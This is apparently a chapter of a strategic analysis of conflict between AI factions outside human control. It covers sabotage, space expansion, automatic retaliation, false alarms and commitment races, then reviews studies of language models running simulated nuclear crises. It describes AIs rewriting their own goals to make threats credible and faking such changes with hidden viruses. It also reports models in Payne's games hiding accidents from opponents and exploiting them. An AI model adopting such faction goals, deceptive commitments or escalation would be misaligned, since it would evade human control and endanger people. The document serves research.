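AI factions would have the same basic reason as states to sabotage each other, since neither could trust a much stronger rival to leave it alone. AI factions would probably take the danger more seriously than states do. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why states might not fight a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed country for an activity that looked harmless. An AI faction would know from its own history what automated research can do. It would still have to fear retaliation, but it might accept that risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues' comparison with the Cuban missile crisis suggests that states might do the same.

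Limited sabotage would be harder between AI factions than between countries. A country can survive the loss of an AI data centre, but an AI faction may use the same chips to do research, run its defences and run itself. A rival might intend only to delay a research project, but the faction could reasonably see the attack as an attempt to kill it. A faction could reduce this danger by doing its research at separate sites, which a rival could damage without threatening the faction's survival. This would be equivalent to building data centres away from cities, but it would leave the faction's best research exposed.

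Progress might also be harder to observe. Spies can recruit unhappy employees at an AI company or notice that its leading scientists have stopped publishing. A faction made of loyal copies offers neither opportunity, and it could switch existing chips from routine work to self-improvement without building anything new. But a rival of similar design might have a good idea of the next breakthrough, because it was working on the same problem.

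The fear of losing control partly carries over. A faction that designs a much more capable successor has to make sure the successor keeps the faction's goals. If it can't, it has its own reason to hold back, and its rivals have a further reason to stop it, since they might have to deal with an AI whose goals nobody chose. Factions unsure of their successors might agree to limit self-improvement even if they agreed on little else. A faction that solved this problem would have much less to fear from improving itself faster.

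### Expansion into space

Space offers far more energy and material than the Earth, so a faction that got there first might gain a lasting lead even if the balance on Earth had held for years. It could send out probes that use local material to build factories, defences and copies of themselves. If established colonies are hard to conquer, the first faction to settle would keep what it had taken.

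Launching first matters less than it seems. Suppose one faction sends a fleet at 50% of the speed of light, and its rival follows a year later at 55%. The second fleet overtakes the first after only 5.5 light-years, a little farther than the nearest star. A faction might do better to spend another year on faster ships, unless its rival could use the delay to stop it from launching at all.

A faction that controlled the space around the Earth, or most of the energy in the solar system, might be able to stop its rivals' launches. It would have to keep blocking them until its own colonies were too strong to dislodge, perhaps for thousands of years or longer for distant galaxies. The rivals would have a strong reason to break the blockade before it was complete. In Powell's terms, the first successful launches could shift power suddenly, like the loss of a mountain pass.

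Once several factions have distant colonies, their standoff may be safer than the one on Earth. A fleet sent to attack a colony 10 light-years away at 10% of the speed of light would take 100 years to arrive, but the light from its launch would arrive after 10, so a colony that is watching would have 90 years to prepare. If the fleet travelled at 90% of the speed of light, the colony would have only about 13 months. The attacker also has to bring everything it needs, while the defender can draw on a whole planetary system.

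That advantage applies mainly to conquest. An attacker that only wants to destroy a colony can send projectiles instead of an army. One kilogram travelling at 90% of the speed of light carries about as much energy as 28 million tons of TNT, and a planet cannot move out of the way. Small settlements scattered through space would be much harder to hit. A faction spread over many stars would be almost impossible to disarm in a single attack, although its retaliation might take decades to arrive.

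The dangerous period would be between the first launches and the first secure colonies. The factions could try to agree beforehand on how to divide space, as the three AIs do in the 2026 scenario. But a faction that expected to control all the launch routes within a few years would have trouble convincing the others that it would share them.

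## Automatic retaliation and false alarms

A faction that has just lost its data centres and factories gains nothing by destroying its attacker's. The attacker could also offer to serve some of the loser's goals in return for surrender. A faction that wants paperclips, for example, might prefer a promise of a few paperclips over revenge. A rival that expects its target not to retaliate has less to fear from attacking, however many of the target's weapons would survive.

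Suppose, as in an earlier example, that an attacker values victory at 1, the standoff at 0.5 and a war with retaliation at −9. If the victim is sure to use any weapons that survive, the attacker needs a 95% chance of disarming it before an attack makes sense. If the victim would use them only half the time and otherwise surrender, a 90% chance is enough. If it would use them one time in ten, 50% is enough.

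A faction would have reason to retaliate if it still had hidden copies to protect or if a third rival were watching. Without such a reason, its threat to retaliate is doubtful unless it has made retaliation automatic.

### Threats that leave no choice

Schelling looked for ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would be ruinous. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump, the other has little reason to believe it, since both would die. But if the first climber moves closer to the edge, both are more likely to fall by accident, and the second may give in. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A driver in a game of Chicken can go further and throw the steering wheel out of the car, so only the other driver can swerve.

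In 1960, Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described an extreme case of automatic retaliation, an imaginary Doomsday Machine whose computer would destroy all human life if its sensors detected a forbidden attack. An enemy could hardly doubt that such a machine would retaliate. Kahn objected that nobody could control it, so a single fault might kill everyone. A doomsday machine also cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built one but not yet announced it when the American bombers set off.

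### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, so that a sudden strike on its leaders could not prevent it from launching its missiles. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described how it worked, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. The General Staff switched it on by sending a radio station part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. If the station then lost contact with the General Staff and its instruments detected nuclear explosions nearby, it sent a launch order to special rockets. During a flight of about 30 minutes, these rockets would pass over the missile fields and transmit the order to the missiles without any action by local crews. In a test on 13 November 1984, one such rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which took off towards a test area in Kamchatka.

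Accounts differ on how much people had to decide. Blair describes a small team at the radio station that carried out certain mechanical steps while everything else was automatic. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the system passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports conflicting testimony about a version in which sensors alone would launch the command rockets. General Danilevich said the Soviets had considered such a trigger too dangerous and unreliable and stopped work on it. Several other officials said the Soviets had deployed it but would have activated it only in a crisis. There is good evidence for the command rockets and for a human decision to switch the system on, but much weaker evidence for a fully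 automatic trigger.

Two men who worked on Perimeter, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said its purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who saw signs of an attack might feel he had to launch before the missiles landed. If he knew that retaliation would follow even after his death, he could wait to see whether the attack was real. This may also explain why Moscow kept the system secret, since Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders even if the Americans had never heard of it. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), says the Soviets worried that the Americans could disable the system if they knew about it.

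Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions. Both superpowers also planned for launch on warning, which means launching when sensors indicate an incoming attack. Blair (2014) calls this accident-prone. An AI faction would be much less likely to start a war by mistake if its trigger waited for confirmed damage, but the trigger and enough weapons would then have to survive that damage.

### Whether automatic threats are more believable

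No government is on record as having used an automatic launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the idea with survey experiments in *Delegating Destruction*. In September 2023 they asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Some participants, chosen at random, read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically, and that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed it was switched on.

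Compared with participants who read that Putin would decide, those who read about the automatic system put the chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed the line about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20% compared with 10.9%).

The wording may have exaggerated these effects, because it stressed that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this emphasis in a second experiment, with about 1,060 people, in February 2024. Participants still found the automatic threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

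In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz showed both versions of the threat to 117 Members of Parliament, in random order. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in either case, and did not think an accident was significantly more likely with the automatic system. Yet their support for crossing Putin's line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automatic system, or may have thought that backing down from it would be easier to justify to the public.

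Automation seems to strengthen a threat somewhat, though the studies disagree about how. They also concern a different kind of threat from the one that sustains a standoff. In the studies, Putin used the machine to protect a conquest, while a faction in a standoff would use it to deter its own destruction. The participants were certain that the system was on, which a rival might not be able to confirm. The contrast between a person and a computer also matters less when the faction making the threat is itself a program, since its rival would want to know what that program will do after an attack.

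### Rewriting goals to make threats credible

An AI could make its threats credible by changing its goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested that an AI might add a term to its goals that encourages revenge, even when revenge sets back its other goals, and then reveal this to its opponents. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*.

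Suppose that a faction would lose 100 if attacked and a further 5 if it retaliated. It currently would not retaliate, and it faces a 10% chance of attack, so its expected loss is 10. If it learns to value revenge and its rival knows this, the chance of attack falls to 2%. The faction will now retaliate if attacked, so its expected loss, measured by its old goals, is 0.02 × 105 = 2.1. The change therefore serves its old goals, even though by those goals retaliating would be a waste.

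The change works only if the rival can observe it. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could show each other their code, or submit it to a program that reports only their goals. But a faction would gain even more by only pretending to change. It might, for instance, hide a virus that later restores its old goals. The rival would look for such a virus, and so would the changed faction, because it would no longer want its old goals.

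The ability to rewrite itself also makes an AI's reputation less valuable. People have a reason to keep their promises because lost trust can be hard to regain, but an AI could break a promise and then win back trust by visibly changing its goals. Others therefore have less reason to expect concern for its reputation to keep it honest.

A vengeful faction is also more dangerous when it makes a mistake. In the example, the change reduces the expected loss by 7.9. If retaliating by mistake would start a war in which the faction loses 105, a chance of that mistake above about 7.5% would outweigh the benefit.

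### False alarms in the nuclear age

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, suspected a fault. War on the Rocks recounts that the system showed suspiciously few missiles and that the warning radars had not detected any. Petrov correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

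In 1995, Russian warning systems identified a scientific rocket launched from Norway as a possible submarine-launched Trident missile. The Russian leadership considered an immediate nuclear response and decided against it. When they wrote *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler knew of no other case in which a false warning had led an American or Russian leader to consider launching at once. Other false alarms came from weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and training tapes loaded at the wrong time.

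Bad data can also cause errors in a system whose sensors work properly. The Soviet Union had a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz note that its operators fed it selective data that mostly confirmed their existing beliefs about American aggression. This contributed to a scare in late 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

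### A model of war by mistake

Barrett and colleagues estimated how often such errors might lead to a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, using a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that must happen together to cause a disaster. For a false alarm to start a war in calm times, one type of sensor must give a false signal and another must appear to confirm it. Officers must then take the warning seriously enough to brief the leader, and the leader must order a launch. Between 1977 and 1983, the American system had between 43 and 255 alarms a year at the first stage. At the second stage, it had two in some years and none in others. No American alarm is known to have reached the president as a confident warning of attack.

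These safeguards weaken in a crisis. American officers treated high tension as evidence of attack, so a signal from a single type of sensor could be enough for a confident warning. They also feared sabotage, and in a crisis they would have counted an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

Barrett and colleagues took one serious crisis every 50 years as the most likely rate, with each crisis lasting 13 to 30 days. On these assumptions, the two countries would be in a crisis less than 0.2% of the time, yet crises accounted for about half of the average risk of war by mistake. The median estimate of that risk was 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The median fell to 0.3% if leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times.

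The range is wide because so little is known. No leader has ever launched missiles because of a false alarm, so any estimate of the chance is mostly a statistical guess. The figures for false alarms are decades old, and Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Russian system works much like the American one. The comparison between calm and crisis is more useful for thinking about AI factions than any of the percentages, but even a small yearly risk adds up over a long standoff.

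### What an alarm is worth

A very accurate sensor can still give alarms that are mostly false, because real attacks are rare. Let *a* be the chance that a real attack is under way at a given check, and *f* the chance of an alarm when there is no attack. If the sensor never misses a real attack, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real as

*a* / (*a* + *f*(1 − *a*)).

If the chance of an attack and the chance of a false alarm are both one in a million at each check, an alarm is about 50% likely to be real. If a system retaliated at every alarm, about half of its retaliations would be responses to false alarms, even though its sensor is wrong only once in a million checks.

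More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. A system that checks every second makes about 31.5 million checks a year, so at this error rate it gives about 31 false alarms a year. To average only one false alarm every thousand years, it needs an error rate of about 3 in 100 billion.

Real attacks would probably be much rarer than one every million seconds, or about 31 a year. If the chance of a real attack is 1% a year and there are 31 false alarms a year, only about 0.03% of alarms would be real. With one false alarm every thousand years, about 91% would be real.

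Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms, but it helps less when both sensors can fail for the same reason. Suppose each sensor has a one-in-a-million chance of error every second. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in the same second about once in 32,000 years. If one in every thousand false signals has a cause that affects both sensors, such as a shared software fault, both will be wrong together about once in 32 years. Making each sensor ten times more accurate would not solve this unless it also removed the shared causes.

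Shared software would endanger a faction's sensors as well as its missile sites, because one error could make thousands of sensors appear to confirm an attack. An enemy could also cause the error on purpose. A third faction that wanted its two rivals to destroy each other might feed one of them convincing false evidence that the other was attacking.

Petrov could draw on knowledge that the warning system lacked, and governments have so far been reluctant to give up human judgment as a check. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. An AI faction outside human control could have a separate AI of a different design judge whether an alarm is real, as Petrov did. But that AI's goals might diverge from the faction's, and a rival might try to persuade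 or corrupt it because it could stop retaliation.

### How two automatic systems can set each other off

If two factions both retaliate automatically, a mistake by either one is enough to start a war. If each system launches by mistake once in a thousand years on average, the pair will go to war by mistake about once in 500 years.

The risk is greater if the systems also react to each other's preparations. Suppose A's system mistakes a power failure for sabotage and moves its missiles to a higher state of readiness. B's system detects this and does the same. That seems to confirm the sabotage, so A's system prepares further. This can happen even if both systems follow sensible rules and are right about what the other is doing.

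The chance that a mistake escalates to a launch depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose that ten more steps would lead from the first mistake to a launch, and that each step has a 50% chance of provoking the next. The mistake then leads to a launch about once in a thousand times. If the chance at each step is 90%, it does so about 35% of the time.

Fast systems leave little time to notice an error. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered because only prices had fallen, and they could rise again once people understood what had happened. AI factions could understand a problem much faster than stockbrokers, but this would not help if their weapons acted even faster.

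### Commitment races

A machine that can make a defensive threat credible can also make a demand credible. Miller and colleagues give the example of two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would find anything less than $80 unbearable will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will get nothing because they can't both have $80.

Clifton calls such clashes incompatible commitments. Suppose two factions can either stay flexible or bind themselves to demand 80 out of 100.

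| | B stays flexible | B demands 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50 each | A gets 20, B gets 80 |
| **A demands 80** | A gets 80, B gets 20 | War |

If A can show that it has bound itself first, B does best to accept 20, because the alternative is war. Each faction therefore wants to commit first, which creates a commitment race. If neither can see the other's choice in time, both may demand 80.

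Suppose war is worth 0 to each. A does better by demanding 80 if it thinks B is less than 60% likely to do the same. If each demands 80 60% of the time, neither can do better by changing its strategy, and they go to war 36% of the time. If war is instead worth -100 to each, they demand 80 only 20% of the time and go to war 4% of the time. Making war worse therefore makes it rarer, but rational factions still sometimes risk it.

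The race also rewards committing early, when a faction knows least about its rival. A faction that spends a year studying its rival's strength and values might make a more sensible demand, but by then the rival may have committed to a demand of its own.

A faction could try to remove the incentive to commit first by refusing to give way to anyone who does. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar defence against blackmail, in which an AI changes its goals so that giving in becomes extremely unpleasant to it. But it is hard to decide what counts as blackmail. Demanding $80 out of $100 looks like blackmail, but demanding $50 looks fair, and a barista who won't hand over a coffee without payment is only doing business. Two factions with different ideas of fairness might fight because each thinks it is resisting blackmail.

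### Delay and graduated response

The simplest protection against a false alarm is to wait. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the chance that an alarm is still unexplained falls exponentially with time. If it takes two minutes on average to explain a false alarm, about 8% will still look real after five minutes, but only about one in 22,000 after 20 minutes.

One way to gain that time would be for both countries to keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and prove it, so that any missiles would take longer to arrive. The estimated median risk of war by mistake would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, or to 0.5% if only one country did so. Each country would still have to consider that the other might use the agreement to prepare a surprise attack from close range.

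A faction can safely wait only if its weapons, and the system that fires them, would survive the delay. Otherwise, a rival that knows the faction will wait 20 minutes can plan to disarm it in 15. Waiting is also risky in a commitment race, where a cautious faction may have to choose between a poor share and a war. Both sides would do better if they agreed to put off binding demands, but each would have to be sure that the other had not made one in secret.

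A graduated response limits the damage from a mistake. After a suspected attack on one of its data centres, a faction could destroy one of its rival's and then stop. If the alarm turned out to be false, the faction could pay compensation, which would be difficult after a full retaliation.

But a small response is a weaker deterrent. If a faction gains 10 from destroying a rival's data centre and loses 5 when one of its own is destroyed, it has a reason to keep attacking. The two sides may also disagree about what is proportionate, and each might see the other's reply as a new attack. Soviet officers considered proportionate responses to a limited American strike but, according to Burr and Savranskaya, doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited for long. Graduated response is also no use against a successful disarming strike, which leaves nothing for a second response.

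### Conditional commitments and surrogate goals

Clifton suggests adding fallbacks to commitments. These can have several layers, so that a clash in the second round of bargaining leads to a third. In the example, a rule that splits the total equally when demands clash would give each faction 50 instead of war. Either faction could then demand 80 without causing a disaster.

Before making their demands, the factions would have to agree on such a rule and prove to each other that they had adopted it. They would also have to agree on the fallback. The stronger side might insist on a 70-30 split, and either side could bind itself to an extreme position in the second round as easily as in the first. Adding more layers gives them more chances to agree but can't guarantee that they will.

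Surrogate goals are meant to make threats less harmful when someone carries them out. Clifton describes designing an AI that treats a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would treat a threat against what its overseers value. A blackmailer could then demand resources by threatening to simulate clouds, and would get them if the threat worked. If the threat fails and the blackmailer carries it out, the only result is simulated clouds.

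Miller and colleagues describe a related trick, in which a paperclip AI that expects to meet enemies changes its goals so that it hates green paperclips. Enemies who want to hurt it then make green paperclips, which serves its original goals.

A surrogate goal works only if the AI gives in to surrogate threats exactly as readily as it would to real ones. If it resists them more firmly, a blackmailer will do better to threaten what it really values, and if it gives in more readily, it will attract more blackmail. The blackmailer also has to believe that the surrogate goal is genuine. The method offers no protection against an enemy that gains directly from an attack. A rival that wants to eliminate a competitor will destroy its data centres regardless of any surrogate goal the competitor claims to have.

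Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general version of the idea, called safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have behaved, so they can accept it without first agreeing on who would have won or given way.

In the earlier example, the prize is worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and a war would do 30 worth of damage to each side. The factions could agree to hold a lottery whenever they would otherwise have fought, with A having a 60% chance of getting the whole prize. A would then expect 60 instead of 30, and B 40 instead of 10. Nothing would change in cases where they would have reached a settlement.

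But a painless lottery may change how the factions bargain. A would accept an equal split to avoid a war, but if the alternative is a lottery, A can refuse the split and expect 60, which leaves B with 40 instead of 50. To keep the arrangement safe, both factions have to bargain as if the lottery would do as much damage as the war it replaces. Each has to prove to the other that it will do so, and that it will hand over the prize if it loses. Clifton points out that Oesterheld and Conitzer's version relies on strong abilities to make commitments and disclose information. Factions with those abilities could probably also negotiate disarmament, while factions without them would still have to rely on their weapons and warning systems.

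## How current AI models behave in simulated standoffs

Nobody has seen AI factions in a crisis, but researchers have put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of simulated nuclear arsenals. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes two early experiments from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated conflicts between invented nations, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China war without nuclear options. Developers have since replaced those models, and experiments from 2026 better show how more recent ones behave.

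### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more and better nuclear weapons. The other had a larger army and a leader whom the instructions described as unpredictable and willing to take risks.

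On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intended move (its signal) and chose its real move (its action) without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

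In 95% of games, both sides announced that they were considering nuclear weapons or went further. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat against cities | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% (accidents only) |

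The column for tactical use includes every higher step on the ladder. Two of those steps are threats or preparations rather than strikes, so the column may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons.

No model ever chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which started with a symbolic gesture. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they saw any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the side with the milder action lost territory under the scoring rules, so conceding made things worse unless the opponent conceded on the same turn.

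### Behaviour under a deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and lasted 21.6 turns on average. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns and lasted 11.1 turns on average. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of the open-ended games but in every game with a deadline.

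In one of these games, GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini and would lose for good after turn 20. It held back for 18 turns, often doing less than it had threatened, and on turn 19 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes. Gemini had seen the earlier restraint and predicted an all-out conventional attack. Rivals in a long standoff could make the same mistake. A faction may have kept the peace for years only because it had no urgent reason to break it. In that case, its past restraint would be weak evidence of how it would act if it expected to lose everything soon.

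However, the deadlines came with more frightening stories. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In another, the player's government faced overthrow, and the player was told that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

### All-out war and accidents

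All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of the scenario that promised survival to whoever struck first. GPT-5.2 never chose it but reached it twice because the accident rule turned its choices into attacks on cities. It had issued a final warning in one case and ordered the tactical strikes on turn 19 in the other.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and that Payne's charts count the resulting actions as the models' own behaviour. This is a fair complaint. Payne at one point cites GPT-5.2 as a model willing to go to all-out war, but elsewhere stresses that it stopped short. The critique also notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes or something more escalatory in at most 11% of its actions.

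Accidents happened on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponents about an accident, but no model told its opponent. Some tried to take advantage of the accident instead. Gemini, for example, reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and that it could use this impression to keep territory.

Opponents usually took accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne compares this to the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. But assuming aggression would often have been right, because in the middle range of the ladder Claude went further than it had announced 70% of the time, far more often than accidents alone could explain. A hotline between two AI factions would be less useful if both regularly did more than they announced, because neither would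 have much reason to believe the other's explanation of an accident.

### Whether threats deterred

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated on their next turn after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at or above a tactical strike, Payne gives 18% in the main text and 14% (four of 28) in an appendix. The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated after 77 of them (27%).

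These figures measure how often an opponent backed down, which tests whether threats compel rather than whether they deter. If a model threatens to retaliate for attacks on its cities, and the opponent keeps fighting at the front but leaves the cities alone, the threat may have worked. It would still count as a failure in Payne's figures because the opponent did not de-escalate. Judging the threats would also require knowing how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

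Payne also suggests that credible threats can speed up a conflict, based on a game in which two copies of Claude rated each other's threats as highly credible and still fought to a finish in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other's threats as equally credible, and their game ran for all 40 turns without either going beyond nuclear signalling. With only one game of each kind, played in different scenarios, it is unclear whether credibility sped up the conflict, slowed it down, or had no effect.

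### How far the games resemble a standoff

In Payne's tournament, the game between two copies of GPT-5.2 came closest to a lasting standoff, but even there one side slowly lost territory. The rules made a lasting standoff unlikely. Payne always made one state the aggressor, and neither side gained anything from a peaceful turn. Every game also had a winner, either by knockout or by territory at the end.

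More importantly, the game had no secure second strike. Both sides were destroyed only if they chose all-out war on the same turn. Otherwise the more aggressive side gained territory, so a surprise attack on cities could win the game before the victim could retaliate. The scoring also gave threats against cities much less weight until either side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models a reason to use one early. A faction that expected its rival's hidden missiles to survive an attack would face very different incentives.

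The tournament is therefore better evidence of how these models behave when they must win or lose than of whether they would maintain an armed peace. It is also small, as Payne notes. Each pair of models played six games, spread across different scenarios.

### A game in which peace can last

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game in which the players could stay at peace until the end. In each period, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The best outcome for a player is to attack a peaceful opponent. Mutual peace comes next, then mutual attack, and the worst outcome is to be attacked while doing nothing. The players were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model, and Chupilkin ran 80 games under each of four conditions. Games without an attack stopped after ten periods, but only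 the players in the third condition knew about this limit.

| Condition | Games ending in war | Wars that began in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three players, unknown length | 81% | 59 of 65 |
| Two players, told there are ten periods | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

The third row supports Payne's finding about deadlines, and here only the deadline changed. When the end is known, no one can retaliate after an attack in the last period, so both players expect one. That gives them a reason to attack in the period before, and so on back to the start. Gemini worked through this argument explicitly. Two AI factions could face the same problem if both knew when their standoff had to end, for instance because one would complete a decisive weapon on a known date.

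In the first condition, 29 games got through the opening period without war, and only one of them ended in war later. Much of this apparent safety comes from the fact that the more aggressive players had already gone to war. The Sonnet model, which never attacked in this condition, accounts for 20 of the 28 games that stayed peaceful, so the results don't establish that a standoff becomes safer with age.

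Allowing messages seems to have reduced early attacks, with the number of games that had an attack in the first period falling from 51 to 33. Players could read their opponent's messages only from the second period on, so the prospect of talking, or the change in the instructions, must have made the difference. Some players used their messages to propose useful rules. One GPT-5 player suggested that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce it a period in advance, which would have ruled out surprise attacks if both players had kept to it.

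Like Payne's game, this one has no second strike, since a player that attacks a peaceful opponent gets the best possible result. GPT-5 often attacked at once because that guaranteed it would avoid the worst result. Schelling described much the same fear. Neither experiment tests whether the models would become more patient if they knew they could survive an attack and retaliate.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

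Jensen and colleagues instead tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 short scenarios written by two experts in international relations. Of these, 76 were about escalation and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered each version five times by choosing from a fixed list, for a total of about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening force, or using force, and the force could be conventional or nuclear.

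Each of the eight models chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about escalation, and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. By contrast, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games.

Part of this conflict arises because one study counted answers and the other counted games. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the situations the models faced. A model in the benchmark gave a single recommendation and never saw an opponent respond, while Payne's models were often losing a contest that rewarded escalation.

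Both studies found that pressure can change a model's behaviour. GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use rose by 4.2 percentage points, and DeepSeek's by 8.3, when the prompt said that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike. Five of the eight models showed no significant change. Which country the models advised mattered more. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

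The benchmark's results are also a reason to doubt any finding based on a few games. The five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Many of Payne's games might have gone differently if repeated.

Such inconsistency would also be a problem for arms control between AI factions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no one can currently verify whether an advanced model's decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation. A faction that asked its rival's model how it would behave in a crisis might need to repeat the question many times, and would still learn only how the model behaves in a test.

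GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate about 70% of the time on the benchmark's arms-control questions. When the researchers let the models reject the listed options in a small sample of these questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions attached. Allowing only a plain yes or no can make a cautious negotiator look hostile.

### Whether the models have stable characters

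Payne describes Claude as a calculating hawk and GPT-5.2 as passive until a deadline approaches. In an earlier tournament based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Payne and Alloui-Cros found OpenAI's models highly cooperative and Gemini ruthless. Payne sees striking parallels between those results and the newer ones.

Chupilkin's results show the opposite pattern. GPT-5 was the most warlike model, with war in 96% of its games, and Sonnet was by far the most peaceful, with war in 32.5%. In the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. The model versions differ between studies, but the rules and instructions seem more likely to account for most of the reversal.

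Smaller changes can also have large effects. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a contest where only one side had nuclear weapons. Some recommended a launch far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, found that all eight of its models escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion.

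Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer a plausible reason why models escalate so readily. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, while relatively little explains how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts therefore learns a more aggressive strategy than officials practise.

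Critics mainly object that Payne-style games provide evidence about language models, not people. This matters less when the question is how AI systems would behave. But today's models are playing roles written for them, whereas an AI faction capable of holding territory against a rival would probably have learned from its own experience as well as from human books, and would have something real to lose.

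### Copies of the same model

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many agents from one developer had acted together. This is weak evidence that copies of a model might form a faction.

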